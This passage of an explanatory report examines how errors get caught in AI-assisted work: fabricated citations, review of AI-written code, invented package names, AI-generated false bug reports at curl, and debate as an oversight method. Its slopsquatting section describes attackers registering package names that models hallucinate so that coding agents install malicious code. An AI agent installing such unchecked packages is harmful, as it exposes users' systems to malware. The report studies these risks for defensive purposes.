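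Placeholder author names are another sign of invented references. The reader who commented on the *Lancet* audit searched for references that listed both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. One was a materials science paper with at least nine apparently invented references. The audit did not cover it because PubMed does not index the journal.

Leftover text is evidence of AI use, but not necessarily of an error. One of the "oaicite" markers in the health report was attached to a *New York Times* product guide on baby formula, which may have been a good source. A document without such text may still contain invented references, since authors can delete the text in seconds. Within a day, the White House removed both markers that the *Washington Post* was tracking, which was much easier than checking 522 references.

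These searches therefore mostly catch careless authors. *Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions* suggests this is why AI-related retractions are rare in the United States and Britain, where authors may produce more fluent text. That is plausible, but the data can't rule out that authors there submit fewer such papers.

### Retraction or correction

Researchers disagree about what journals should do when they find a fabricated reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of leading medical journals, argued in a commentary on the audit that journals should retract the paper containing it. They hold authors responsible for everything in their papers and think retractions might lead others to check their references more carefully.

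Topaz would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on the fabricated references. In one paper he audited, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and he thinks a correction may be more proportionate where these are incidental to the findings. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, agrees that the decision depends on the role of the citation. The two sides would treat many of the roughly 2,560 papers with one or two fabricated references differently.

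Resnik's criterion can still be strict. He and Mohammad Hosseini argue that references can serve as data in a review article, so inventing them can amount to fabricating data. In the audit, review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers.

The argument from deterrence is weaker than it looks, because few authors face any consequences. Suppose that q is the chance that a paper contains a fabricated reference, a the chance that the publisher acts on it, L the author's loss if that happens and c the cost of checking the references. An author who cares only about this loss will check if

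q × a × L > c.

Suppose q is 5%, checking 40 references takes 40 minutes (c), and authors consider a retraction as bad as losing 100 hours of work, or 6,000 minutes. If a is 1.6%, the share of papers in the audit with any action so far, the expected loss is about five minutes, so checking isn't worthwhile. It would be only if a exceeded 13%. Publishers could make checking worthwhile by acting on more of the errors they learn about, or by running automated checks that reduce c to almost nothing. Automatic retraction would give authors more reason to avoid mistakes, but it could discourage them from reporting their own.

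But a correction that finds a real source for an existing claim does little to show whether the claim is true. In Deloitte's report, six footnotes cited various pages of one nonexistent book. In its first list of corrections, Deloitte replaced the book in all six with a single real chapter, without page numbers, and maintained that the errors did not affect the report's substance.

Replacing fake citations in the US health report changed some claims more than others. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, compared the two versions. A claim about how many adolescents have anxiety stayed almost the same, but now cited a real survey. A claim that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases became a statement that there is "evidence of overprescription", with no figures.

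Topaz and Resnik have the better argument about papers with one incidental fake reference, since retraction would discard findings that may be sound. But a journal that corrects such a paper should also publish what changed in the text and have someone check the other references. Cabanac wants journals to promptly attach an expression of concern, a public warning that a paper may be unreliable, while they decide whether to retract it. This would help readers during the year or more that a retraction can take.

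### What retraction counts can measure

Retraction records show how many papers publishers have withdrawn, how long they took and which reasons they gave. Like court sanction records, these records can't be used to work out how many errors there are or what share readers catch.

Counts of retracted papers also omit errors that were handled in other ways. Cabanac's complaint led to a correction, the World Bank took its report down, and the Australian and US governments replaced theirs.

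Retractions lag publication, so a rise this year may reflect papers from two years ago. If authors started inventing twice as many references tomorrow, the number of retractions might barely change for more than a year. It could also fall if publishers issued corrections instead, even if papers were no more accurate.

An audit makes the counts much more useful because it supplies a denominator. Researchers could follow the 2,810 papers that Topaz and colleagues identified, and record how many of them have been corrected or retracted after three years and who reported each one. That would measure how well publishers deal with fabricated references that someone has already found, but not how they deal with faulty analyses, because nobody has a comparable list of those.

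## Code review of AI-written software

Software developers can usually run the code they review, whereas reviewers of a research paper can rarely rerun the work. Before anyone reads a pull request, other programs may already have compiled the new code, tested it and searched it for known bad patterns. Each check catches errors that people would easily overlook but misses others.

### The filters a change passes

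| Filter | What it stops | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Undefined names, the wrong type of data | Well-formed code that does the wrong thing |
| Tests | Wrong results in the situations they cover | Faults in situations nobody wrote a test for |
| Automated analysis | Known bad patterns, such as a password stored in the code | Violations of rules specific to the product |
| Human review | Misunderstood requirements, missing checks, poor design | Whatever the reviewer doesn't read or think of |
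| Use in production | Faults that crash the program or annoy its users | Faults that nobody triggers or notices |

Many projects lack some of the checks that catch errors in AI-written code. A compiler translates a program into a form that a computer can run, and for languages such as Java it rejects code that uses an undefined name. Python programs run without that check. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes how Devin, an AI coding agent, added a line that uses an undefined variable, `cache`, to a function in the Firecrawl project. The program fails only when someone uses that function, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix the error. A single test of the function would have exposed it, as would an automated analysis tool, which is how the researchers found it.

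### A function without a permission check

The following example is invented. A company asks an AI agent for a function that lets customers view their invoices online, and the agent writes this:

```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice is None:
        raise NotFound()
    return invoice
```

The agent also writes two tests. In one, a customer requests her own invoice and receives it. In the other, she requests an invoice number that doesn't exist and gets an error. Both tests pass. But the function never checks whether the invoice belongs to the person asking for it, so any customer can read other people's invoices by changing the number in the web address. Two lines are missing before the last one:

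```python
    if invoice.customer_id != user.id:
        raise Forbidden()
```

A coverage report would show 100% because the two tests run every line of the function. Coverage is the share of existing lines that the tests ran, so it can't reveal missing code.

The compiler would report no error. An automated analysis tool would probably warn that the function never uses `user`, which is a clue to the fault. But these tools classify an unused argument as a style issue, and developers see many such warnings. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues found 24,444 of them in code that AI tools had written. The warning would also disappear if the function recorded the user's name in a log, even though the fault would still be there.

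Customers wouldn't notice the problem quickly either, because the links on their account pages open only their own invoices. An attacker who tries other invoice numbers might be the first to notice.

Only the reviewer is left to ask who should be able to see an invoice. A good test would log in as one customer, request another's invoice and check that the request is refused. It takes a minute to write, but someone has to think of it, and an agent that left the access rule out of the code will probably leave it out of the tests too.

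### How often anyone reviews a change

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counts reviews of AI agents' pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and compares agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| | Agents, all projects | Agents, projects with both | People, projects with both |
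|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 16% | 30% | 31% |

Across all projects (the first column), only about one pull request in six had a human reviewer. But where agents and people worked on the same projects, human reviewers were about as likely to look at an agent's pull request as at a person's. The low overall figure therefore seems to be due more to which projects agents work on than to reviewers avoiding their code.

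In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. The remaining comments include short remarks such as "thanks", so fewer pull requests received a real examination than the table suggests. But a developer who directs an agent may read its code closely and merge it without recording a review.

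Popular projects seem to give agents' pull requests more attention. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests from agents in projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. Only 11% had no human comment, though a comment isn't necessarily a review. Maintainers merged 61% of the total.

In another sample, from *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's, most of them without revision. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of how many faults reviewers find, because most rejections had other causes, such as another developer already making the same change. Reviewers can also accept a change without weighing the complexity it adds. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agents' pull requests that maintainers accepted or rejected without discussion. About 37% made the code more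 complex, but this did not affect whether maintainers accepted them.

AI systems now do much of the reviewing. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopted coding agents.

### How many planted vulnerabilities reviewers find

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 developers reviewed a code change with one of two planted vulnerabilities. One was SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker run database commands through an input field. The other was a missing check on a quantity, which might let a customer order a negative number of items.

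Overall, 45% of the developers found the vulnerability, and another 14% found it after the researchers told them that the code contained one. The remaining 41% never found it, and nine in ten of them had been given the code with the quantity flaw. If about half the developers were given each flaw, roughly three-quarters of those given the quantity flaw missed it even after the warning.

Developers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the quantity flaw. SQL injection has a recognizable form that developers learn to look for, whereas the quantity flaw is a missing check, like the one in the invoice function.

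The effect of the warning suggests some reviewers can find security flaws but don't look for them unless prompted. A team could prompt them with a standard question on every review, such as who is allowed to use the new function. This would probably help less than the warning did, because participants knew the code contained a vulnerability. Reviewers who answer the same question on a hundred harmless changes may start answering it without checking the code.

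### Whether an AI label changes the review

Developers say they review AI-written code more strictly. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code. If some doubt remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written pull request, but only 19% would block one written by a person.

Experiments have mostly found smaller differences in what reviewers do. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. For each participant, they randomly chose which pieces to label as written with AI and which to attribute to a junior or a senior engineer. The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings or the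 number of comments, but reviewers rated identical code as less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior engineer.

Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code, so people who rarely use it might react differently. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) report an eye-tracking experiment on code review. They took code that people had written before AI coding tools were common, planted faults in it and labeled some passages as AI-generated. The 32 participants looked at labeled passages for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements suggested that they read no more thoroughly.

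Neither experiment measured whether the label helped people find the planted bugs. Butler and colleagues counted comments without scoring them against the bugs, and Khojah and colleagues told participants that their performance would not be assessed. The closest test is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues, labeling the revision as AI-written or human-written had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

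A smaller study had a more encouraging result. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang and colleagues told only some of their 28 participants that GitHub's Copilot had generated the code. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, those who knew checked more and repaired the code better. But they had to understand the code to repair it, whereas a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it.

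Labels are easy to add and may help a little. Singh and colleagues' result suggests that simpler changes would help more, but agents can easily produce long, complicated ones.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In code review, it can affect how people treat AI-written code and how they use an AI reviewer's comments. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

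*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested developers on code with planted issues. Those who saw an automated review before writing their own found almost no planted issues beyond the ones it listed. They found no more planted issues in total than developers who worked without help, although their reviews listed more issues of other kinds.

A simple calculation shows how a useful tool can fail to improve the result. Let a be the share of bugs that the AI reviewer finds and h the share of the remaining bugs that the person finds. Together they find

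a + (1 − a) × h.

Suppose an AI reviewer finds 40% of the bugs and a person working alone finds 45%. If the person searches just as carefully with the AI's list in hand, and the two miss bugs independently, together they find 67%. If the person mostly checks the list and finds only 8% of the bugs the AI missed, together they find about 45%, the same as the person alone. If the person finds less than 8% of those bugs, the two together find fewer than the person would alone.

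People who write code with AI can also become overconfident. Rahman, Alam and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. However, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that developers eventually keep only 52% of an AI's suggestions.

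Hiding the AI's comments until the human reviewer has submitted a review can reduce automation bias. This takes more time than starting from the AI's list, since the reviewer will report some bugs that the AI has already found. A project could limit this to changes that affect permissions, payments or personal data.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,800 pull requests from 100 projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that somebody later found and fixed. A bug counted as caught if it was among the reviewer's top five comments. The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found only afterwards.

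The 64.2% is good evidence that AI reviewers can find many bugs that people miss, since these bugs had got past whatever review took place. But the difference between the two figures suggests that people and AI tend to miss some of the same bugs. If their misses were unrelated, the AI would probably have done about equally well on both groups. The test excludes bugs that nobody has found yet, which may be even harder to find.

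The AI reviewers did worse on large pull requests, on less severe bugs and on bugs that a reviewer can recognize only by connecting distant parts of the program. Human reviewers also find large pull requests hard and most need help with them, but adding an AI reviewer may help least there.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports much lower catch rates. It turned 584 known defects from open-source projects into review tasks, and the strongest systems it tested detected only about a third of them. Google's commercial product Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. The two tests used different bugs and systems, so their results don't conflict. But a team can't assume that the product it buys will perform as well as the best model in a test.

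Some defects are especially hard to find by reading code. In an earlier version of the test, *CR-Bench* (2026), all four AI reviewers were good at finding structural defects and problems in how parts of a program connect. But none found any of the memory problems, which usually appear only when the program runs.

An AI reviewer can also miss a bug because it lacks the necessary information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one page count, in every run. When finding the bug required business knowledge that was not in the code, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. The experiments are small, but the result is plausible for the invoice function, since some models might infer that invoices are private. They wouldn't need to infer this if the specification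 stated that customers may see only their own invoices.

False alarms are harder to measure than catches, because a comment that doesn't match the known bug may still be correct. If a reviewer makes five comments on every pull request and catches the known bug in 64% of pull requests, about 13% of its comments identify that bug. The rest could range from other real bugs to useless comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* reports that developers at one company marked 26.2% of an AI reviewer's comments "Won't Fix" or "Closed" without acting on them. This is only a rough guide to false alarms, since developers may leave a real but minor fault alone, and the figure comes from a 2024 tool.

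AI tools have also found real faults in mature software. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the curl project had fixed more than 100 issues that AI tools found, including some that conventional analysis tools could not look for. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, cautioned that a person still has to sort through the tools' findings.

### Issues that remain in merged code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues measured what happens to detectable problems after AI tools introduce them. They collected 304,362 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,275 GitHub projects and followed each problem in four steps:

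1. They selected commits whose records name one of five AI coding tools as an author or coauthor.
2. They ran automated analysis on each changed file as it was before and after the commit.
3. They counted a problem as introduced if it appeared only afterwards, on a line that the commit had changed.
4. They analyzed the latest version of the file and looked for the same problem with similar code around it.

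They found 484,606 issues. Most were code smells, which make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail.

| Kind of issue | Share of all issues | Share that survived to the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Code smell | 89.1% | 22.7% |
| Bug that can make the program fail | 5.8% | 30.3% |
| Security issue | 5.1% | 41.1% |
| All | 100% | 24.2% |

A revised version of the paper, based on a slightly different set of commits, gives 22.7% for all issues.

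Developers may have noticed some of the surviving issues and decided that they were harmless or not worth fixing. Of the security issues, 1,718 were warnings that a program imports a standard Python module for running other programs, which is often safe. Such warnings may partly explain why security issues survived most often. Another explanation is that insecure code usually keeps working, so its users have nothing to complain about.

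The study also counts an issue as resolved if a developer deletes or rewrites the file for some other reason, even if nobody noticed the issue. Some resolved issues had got past every check before merging. The undefined variable in Firecrawl, for example, was in the program for 42 days before it was removed.

Issues more than nine months old survived less often (19.2%) than those from the last three months (24.8%), which developers had had less time to fix.

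The study counts only what automated analysis can detect, so its security figures leave out most faults like the one in the invoice function. The researchers also had no comparable set of purely human commits, because developers often use AI without recording it. So the survival rates can't show whether AI-written faults last longer than human ones.

### Why people modify agents' code less often

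*Will It Survive?* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026), a study from Concordia University in Montreal, tracked about 210,000 lines of code written by AI agents and by people in 201 projects after maintainers merged them. By the end of 2025, developers had modified or deleted 53.9% of the agents' lines and 69.3% of the people's. After adjusting for features of the project and the pull request, an agent's line was about 16% less likely to be modified at any given time than a person's. Devin was the exception among the agents, with 71.7% of its lines modified.

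The agents' code may have lasted because it had fewer faults and needed fewer changes. It may also have lasted because it got less attention. Rahman and Shihab point out that developers tend not to edit code they didn't write, and that some defects may not have surfaced yet.

The reasons for the modifications could help to decide between these explanations. Bug fixes made up 26.3% of modifications to agents' code and 23.0% of those to people's. If these shares apply to lines, developers modified about 14% of agents' lines and 16% of people's to fix a bug:

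0.539 × 0.263 ≈ 0.14 and 0.693 × 0.230 ≈ 0.16.

Most of the difference between the two groups would then come from other changes, such as new features, which are weak evidence about faults.

Even this is uncertain, because the study inferred the reason for each change from keywords in the developer's description. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, later compared keyword rules with people's classifications and found poor agreement. They also compared code lifetimes again in 88 ways, for example by counting each pull request once instead of each line. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, still tended to last longer than people's code. For Devin, the result depended on the method, and its code's lifetime did not detectably differ from that of human code in the same project.

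Other measures also leave open whether AI-written code is better or people are slower to find what is wrong with it. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers undo Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, and that AI agents made the commit just before a bug fix in the same file less often than chance would predict.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, reported about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code, according to a 2025 press release listed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The company benefits if customers believe AI-written code needs more review, and the number of issues found in review doesn't show how many faults remain after merging.

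An audit could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could take a random sample of unmodified code written by agents and by people in the same projects, and have experienced developers search it for faults without knowing who wrote which parts. If the agents' code had just as many faults as the people's, that would suggest it goes unmodified for longer because it gets less attention.

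## Software errors that attackers find first, and false bug reports

The person who searches merged code most closely may be an attacker, who, unlike an opposing lawyer, profits from an error only while it stays secret. This breaks the path from an error to a public record at the fourth step, where the finder reports the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 60% chance of finding a flaw and a 2% chance of reporting it once found, while an ordinary user has a 10% chance of finding it and a 90% chance of reporting it. The company then has a 9% chance of hearing about the flaw from the user and only about a 1% chance from the attacker. It may still learn of the flaw by investigating a break-in, but by then the attacker has used it.

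### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download from a public registry. AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, just as they sometimes cite court cases that don't exist. Unlike an invented case, an invented package can become real, because almost anyone can register the unused name and upload code under it. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), neither PyPI, the Python registry, nor npm, the JavaScript registry, reviews first-time uploads.

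As long as nobody has registered an invented package name, the installation fails and the error is easy to notice. If an attacker registers the name and uploads malicious code, the installation succeeds, and a developer who looks up the package will find it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, warn that comparing names with a list of known packages can't detect such an attack. The term for this attack, "slopsquatting", dates from April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

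*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a developer's own computer, and its software flagged 179 of their package recommendations as likely false. Half of the flagged names did not exist on PyPI. The other half had registry entries that looked suspicious, but checking only whether the names existed would not have flagged them. Some of those packages may be harmless.

Spracklen and colleagues did the first large study of how often models invent package names. They gave programming questions to 16 models and took package names from the installation commands in the 576,000 code samples the models produced. They also asked each model which packages were needed. Of the 2.23 million names they collected, 19.7% were not in the package registries. These included 205,474 different invented names. Churilov later gave the same questions to five newer models.

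| Study | Models | Invented share of package names |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Commercial models, up to early 2024 | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Open models, up to early 2024 | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Five models released from October 2025 to March 2026 | 3.6–5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) | Eight models, some very small (Python only) | 24.7% |

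The best model of 2024 was already at 3.6%, so leading models had barely improved by early 2026. But Churilov did not test agents that can search for packages, and these may do much better. In the test of eight models, adding retrieved reference material cut the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%.

Simple lookups can also exaggerate the problem. Churilov's earlier versions gave rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted correct code as wrong. Python programs load some packages under a name that differs from the registry's, such as "PIL" for the image package Pillow.

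### Which invented names are useful to an attacker

An attacker gains little from a name that a model invents only once. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025), which examined code from real conversations with chatbots, found that newer models mostly invent one-off package names. Churilov's counts suggest that most invented names are one-offs but that a few recur often. All five models invented the same 104 names, which account for 5% of the 2,282 different names he found and 42% of the times a model recommended an invented package. Registries could therefore remove much of the risk by blocking a short list of names, and PyPI already prohibits some.

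Few people seem to be registering these names so far. By November 2026, about six months after Churilov's test, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, at least one of which contained malware. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

Churilov had accidentally left his list of shared names public for those six months. People registered 1.0% of the names on it and 1.1% of the others, so publication had no visible effect. This is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe, because the comparison could reliably detect only a roughly tenfold increase in registrations.

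The clearest real-world case ended harmlessly. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by the security researcher Eriksen, describes how 237 GitHub projects came to include instructions for AI agents to install `react-codeshift`, a package that had never existed. People had copied the instructions between projects, and even translated them into Japanese, without checking the name. In January 2026, Eriksen registered an empty package under that name, and some agents then downloaded it.

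There is less evidence of actual attacks. Particle News reports that Koi Security found a campaign of 126 malicious packages, downloaded more than 86,000 times, that used names models might recommend. This doesn't show that a model recommended them to anyone. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes a larger campaign whose package names combined recurring terms, but does not connect them with AI output. Successful attacks could also go unrecorded, since a victim who finds malware may never learn why a developer chose that package.

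### Paying people to report flaws

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw privately, so that the software's owner can fix it before announcing it. It is meant to make reporting more attractive than secrecy. If B is the payment and G is what the finder expects to gain from misusing or selling the flaw, after allowing for the risk of prosecution, a finder who cares only about money reports it when

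B > G.

Bug bounties rarely seem large enough to persuade a criminal who has found a serious flaw to report it. Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, had a bounty program from April 2019 to January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. The bounties probably worked mostly by giving honest people a reason to look for flaws before attackers found them.

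A bounty also rewards guessing. Someone with a doubtful report gains by submitting it if

p × B > c,

where p is the chance that the project accepts it and c is the cost of preparing it. If B is $1,000 and p is 2%, the expected reward is $20. Few people would spend six hours writing a report for that, but many might spend five minutes asking a chatbot for one. The hours it takes to establish that the report is false don't appear in the formula, because the project bears that cost.

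### False reports at curl

This is roughly what happened to curl in 2025. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 27 December 2025 mentions nine reports of suspected vulnerabilities in one week. The team had confirmed only one of them. Some took "a substantial amount of time to debunk", and one was 736 lines long. In January 2026, seven bounty submissions arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*.

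Stenberg tried several remedies. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. He also shamed people publicly, which helped, but not enough.

Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". It also moved its reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg called that move a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

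The false reports then largely stopped. In April, Stenberg wrote that the share of reports the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to its 2024 level of 15% to 16% or slightly above, even though almost every report now involved AI. In the autumn, he wrote that he no longer calls such reports slop, because they are typically accurate, though still much too long.

Ending the bounty may have helped, but better AI tools were probably the main cause. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were also receiving more and better reports.

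### How false alarms lower the catch rate

A report of a real flaw does no good until someone confirms it. Suppose a team has 20 hours a week to check reports, takes them in random order, and needs two hours to confirm a real flaw. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Reports per week | Real flaws among them | Time to dismiss a false report | Hours needed | Real flaws confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
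| 10 | 2 | 2 hours | 20 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 hours | 80 | 0.5 on average |
| 40 | 2 | 10 minutes | 10 | 2 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 minutes | 43 | 9 |

Thirty extra false reports cut the share of real flaws that the team confirms from 100% to 25%, even though people had found and reported those flaws. The team could instead spend half an hour on every report, but would then miss flaws that take longer to understand.

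The third row suggests making false reports easy to dismiss. A project could require each report to include a program that triggers the flaw, and reject the report if the program fails to do so. Stenberg says that writing such a program used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work, but now takes "just a prompt or two".

This doesn't solve the problem in the last row, where many reports are real. The team confirms more flaws than ever, but 11 of the 20 are still waiting at the end of the week.

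Curl has come close to this. It received 18 reports on one day in May 2026, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026. He was spending almost all his working days on them, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. In July the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could recover. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while.

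### Real flaws in volume

In the roughly ten months to May 2026, AI tools led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Paganini (2026) reports in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* that the June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of them found by the AI security company AISLE. One had been in the code for 25 years.

curl's October release fixed 22 flaws, including one that could, under unlikely conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. That flaw was only the third since 2021 that the curl project had rated "high". A researcher at Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner, the company's service for checking open-source software.

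These tools are less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. In November 2026, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

So 11% of the scanner's reports identified vulnerabilities, and 91% identified a real problem of some kind. Users would have reported few of these problems because, according to Stenberg, AI tends to find bugs that no user has run into. The team still had to read all 45 reports, and 11 of the bugs remained unfixed when he wrote about them.

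### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Attackers can use the same tools. Stenberg thinks this is probably a good time for them, because they can find many flaws before projects have the people and time to fix them.

The similarity of the tools also helps defenders. Curl now receives detailed duplicate reports, which suggests that people searching with AI often find the same flaws. A project that scans its own code first can therefore remove many of the flaws that attackers would have found. Let o be the share of those flaws that the project also finds, and f the share of its finds that it fixes, and users install, before an attack. The share left for attackers is

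1 − o × f.

If o is 80% and f is 50%, attackers can still use 60% of the flaws they have found. Better searching that raises o to 90% lowers that share to 55%, while faster repair that raises f to 75% lowers it to 40%. With numbers like these, faster repair protects users more than better searching does.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, has paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% for finding bugs and 20% for fixing them. It has stopped taking submissions because AI-assisted discovery has changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, then had to pause its own bounty, which depended on the fund (Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

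Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly instead of privately, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. It still handles serious flaws privately. Stenberg admits that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit flaws, but the change seems reasonable for the less serious ones if outsiders do help.

Well-run projects that scan their code and fix it quickly will probably gain more from these tools than attackers do. Attackers probably have the advantage over projects with nobody to handle the reports, and over people who don't install updates. Curl's fixes don't reach everyone. A large US power infrastructure company asked Stenberg to update a copy of curl's code that its scanner had flagged as vulnerable. He couldn't, because another application had installed it, and only that application's maker could safely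 replace it.

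## AI critics and debate as deliberate opponents

Attackers search hard for errors but keep what they find secret. Opposing lawyers report errors, but they search only where it helps their client. AI developers can try to build an opponent that avoids both problems, because they choose what to reward it for.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate between two AI systems, judged by a human. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and people can supervise systems that know far more than people do.

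### How a debate narrows to one claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large pull request might go. One AI writes the code, and a second AI, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step and maintains that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program uses). The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation doesn't match the version running in production. A person can quickly check which version is running without reading the rest of the pull request.

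The judge can have little to check even when the problem is huge. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, an AI claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). It must split its count between the two halves of the range, and its opponent picks the half with the wrong count.

| Range in dispute | Claimed primes | Actual primes | How the AI divides its claim |
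|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | None at 14, 1 at 15 |

Each step of the debate halves the disputed range, so after 30 steps a false count of the primes below a billion comes down to a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number, for example 15, is prime.

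Irving and colleagues also proved that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters have limits, so the result shows what debate could achieve in principle.

In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", two agents argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only the pixels the agents revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

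### Debates before human judges

In early experiments with people, judges answered reading comprehension questions about a story of which they could see only the passages that debaters quoted. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

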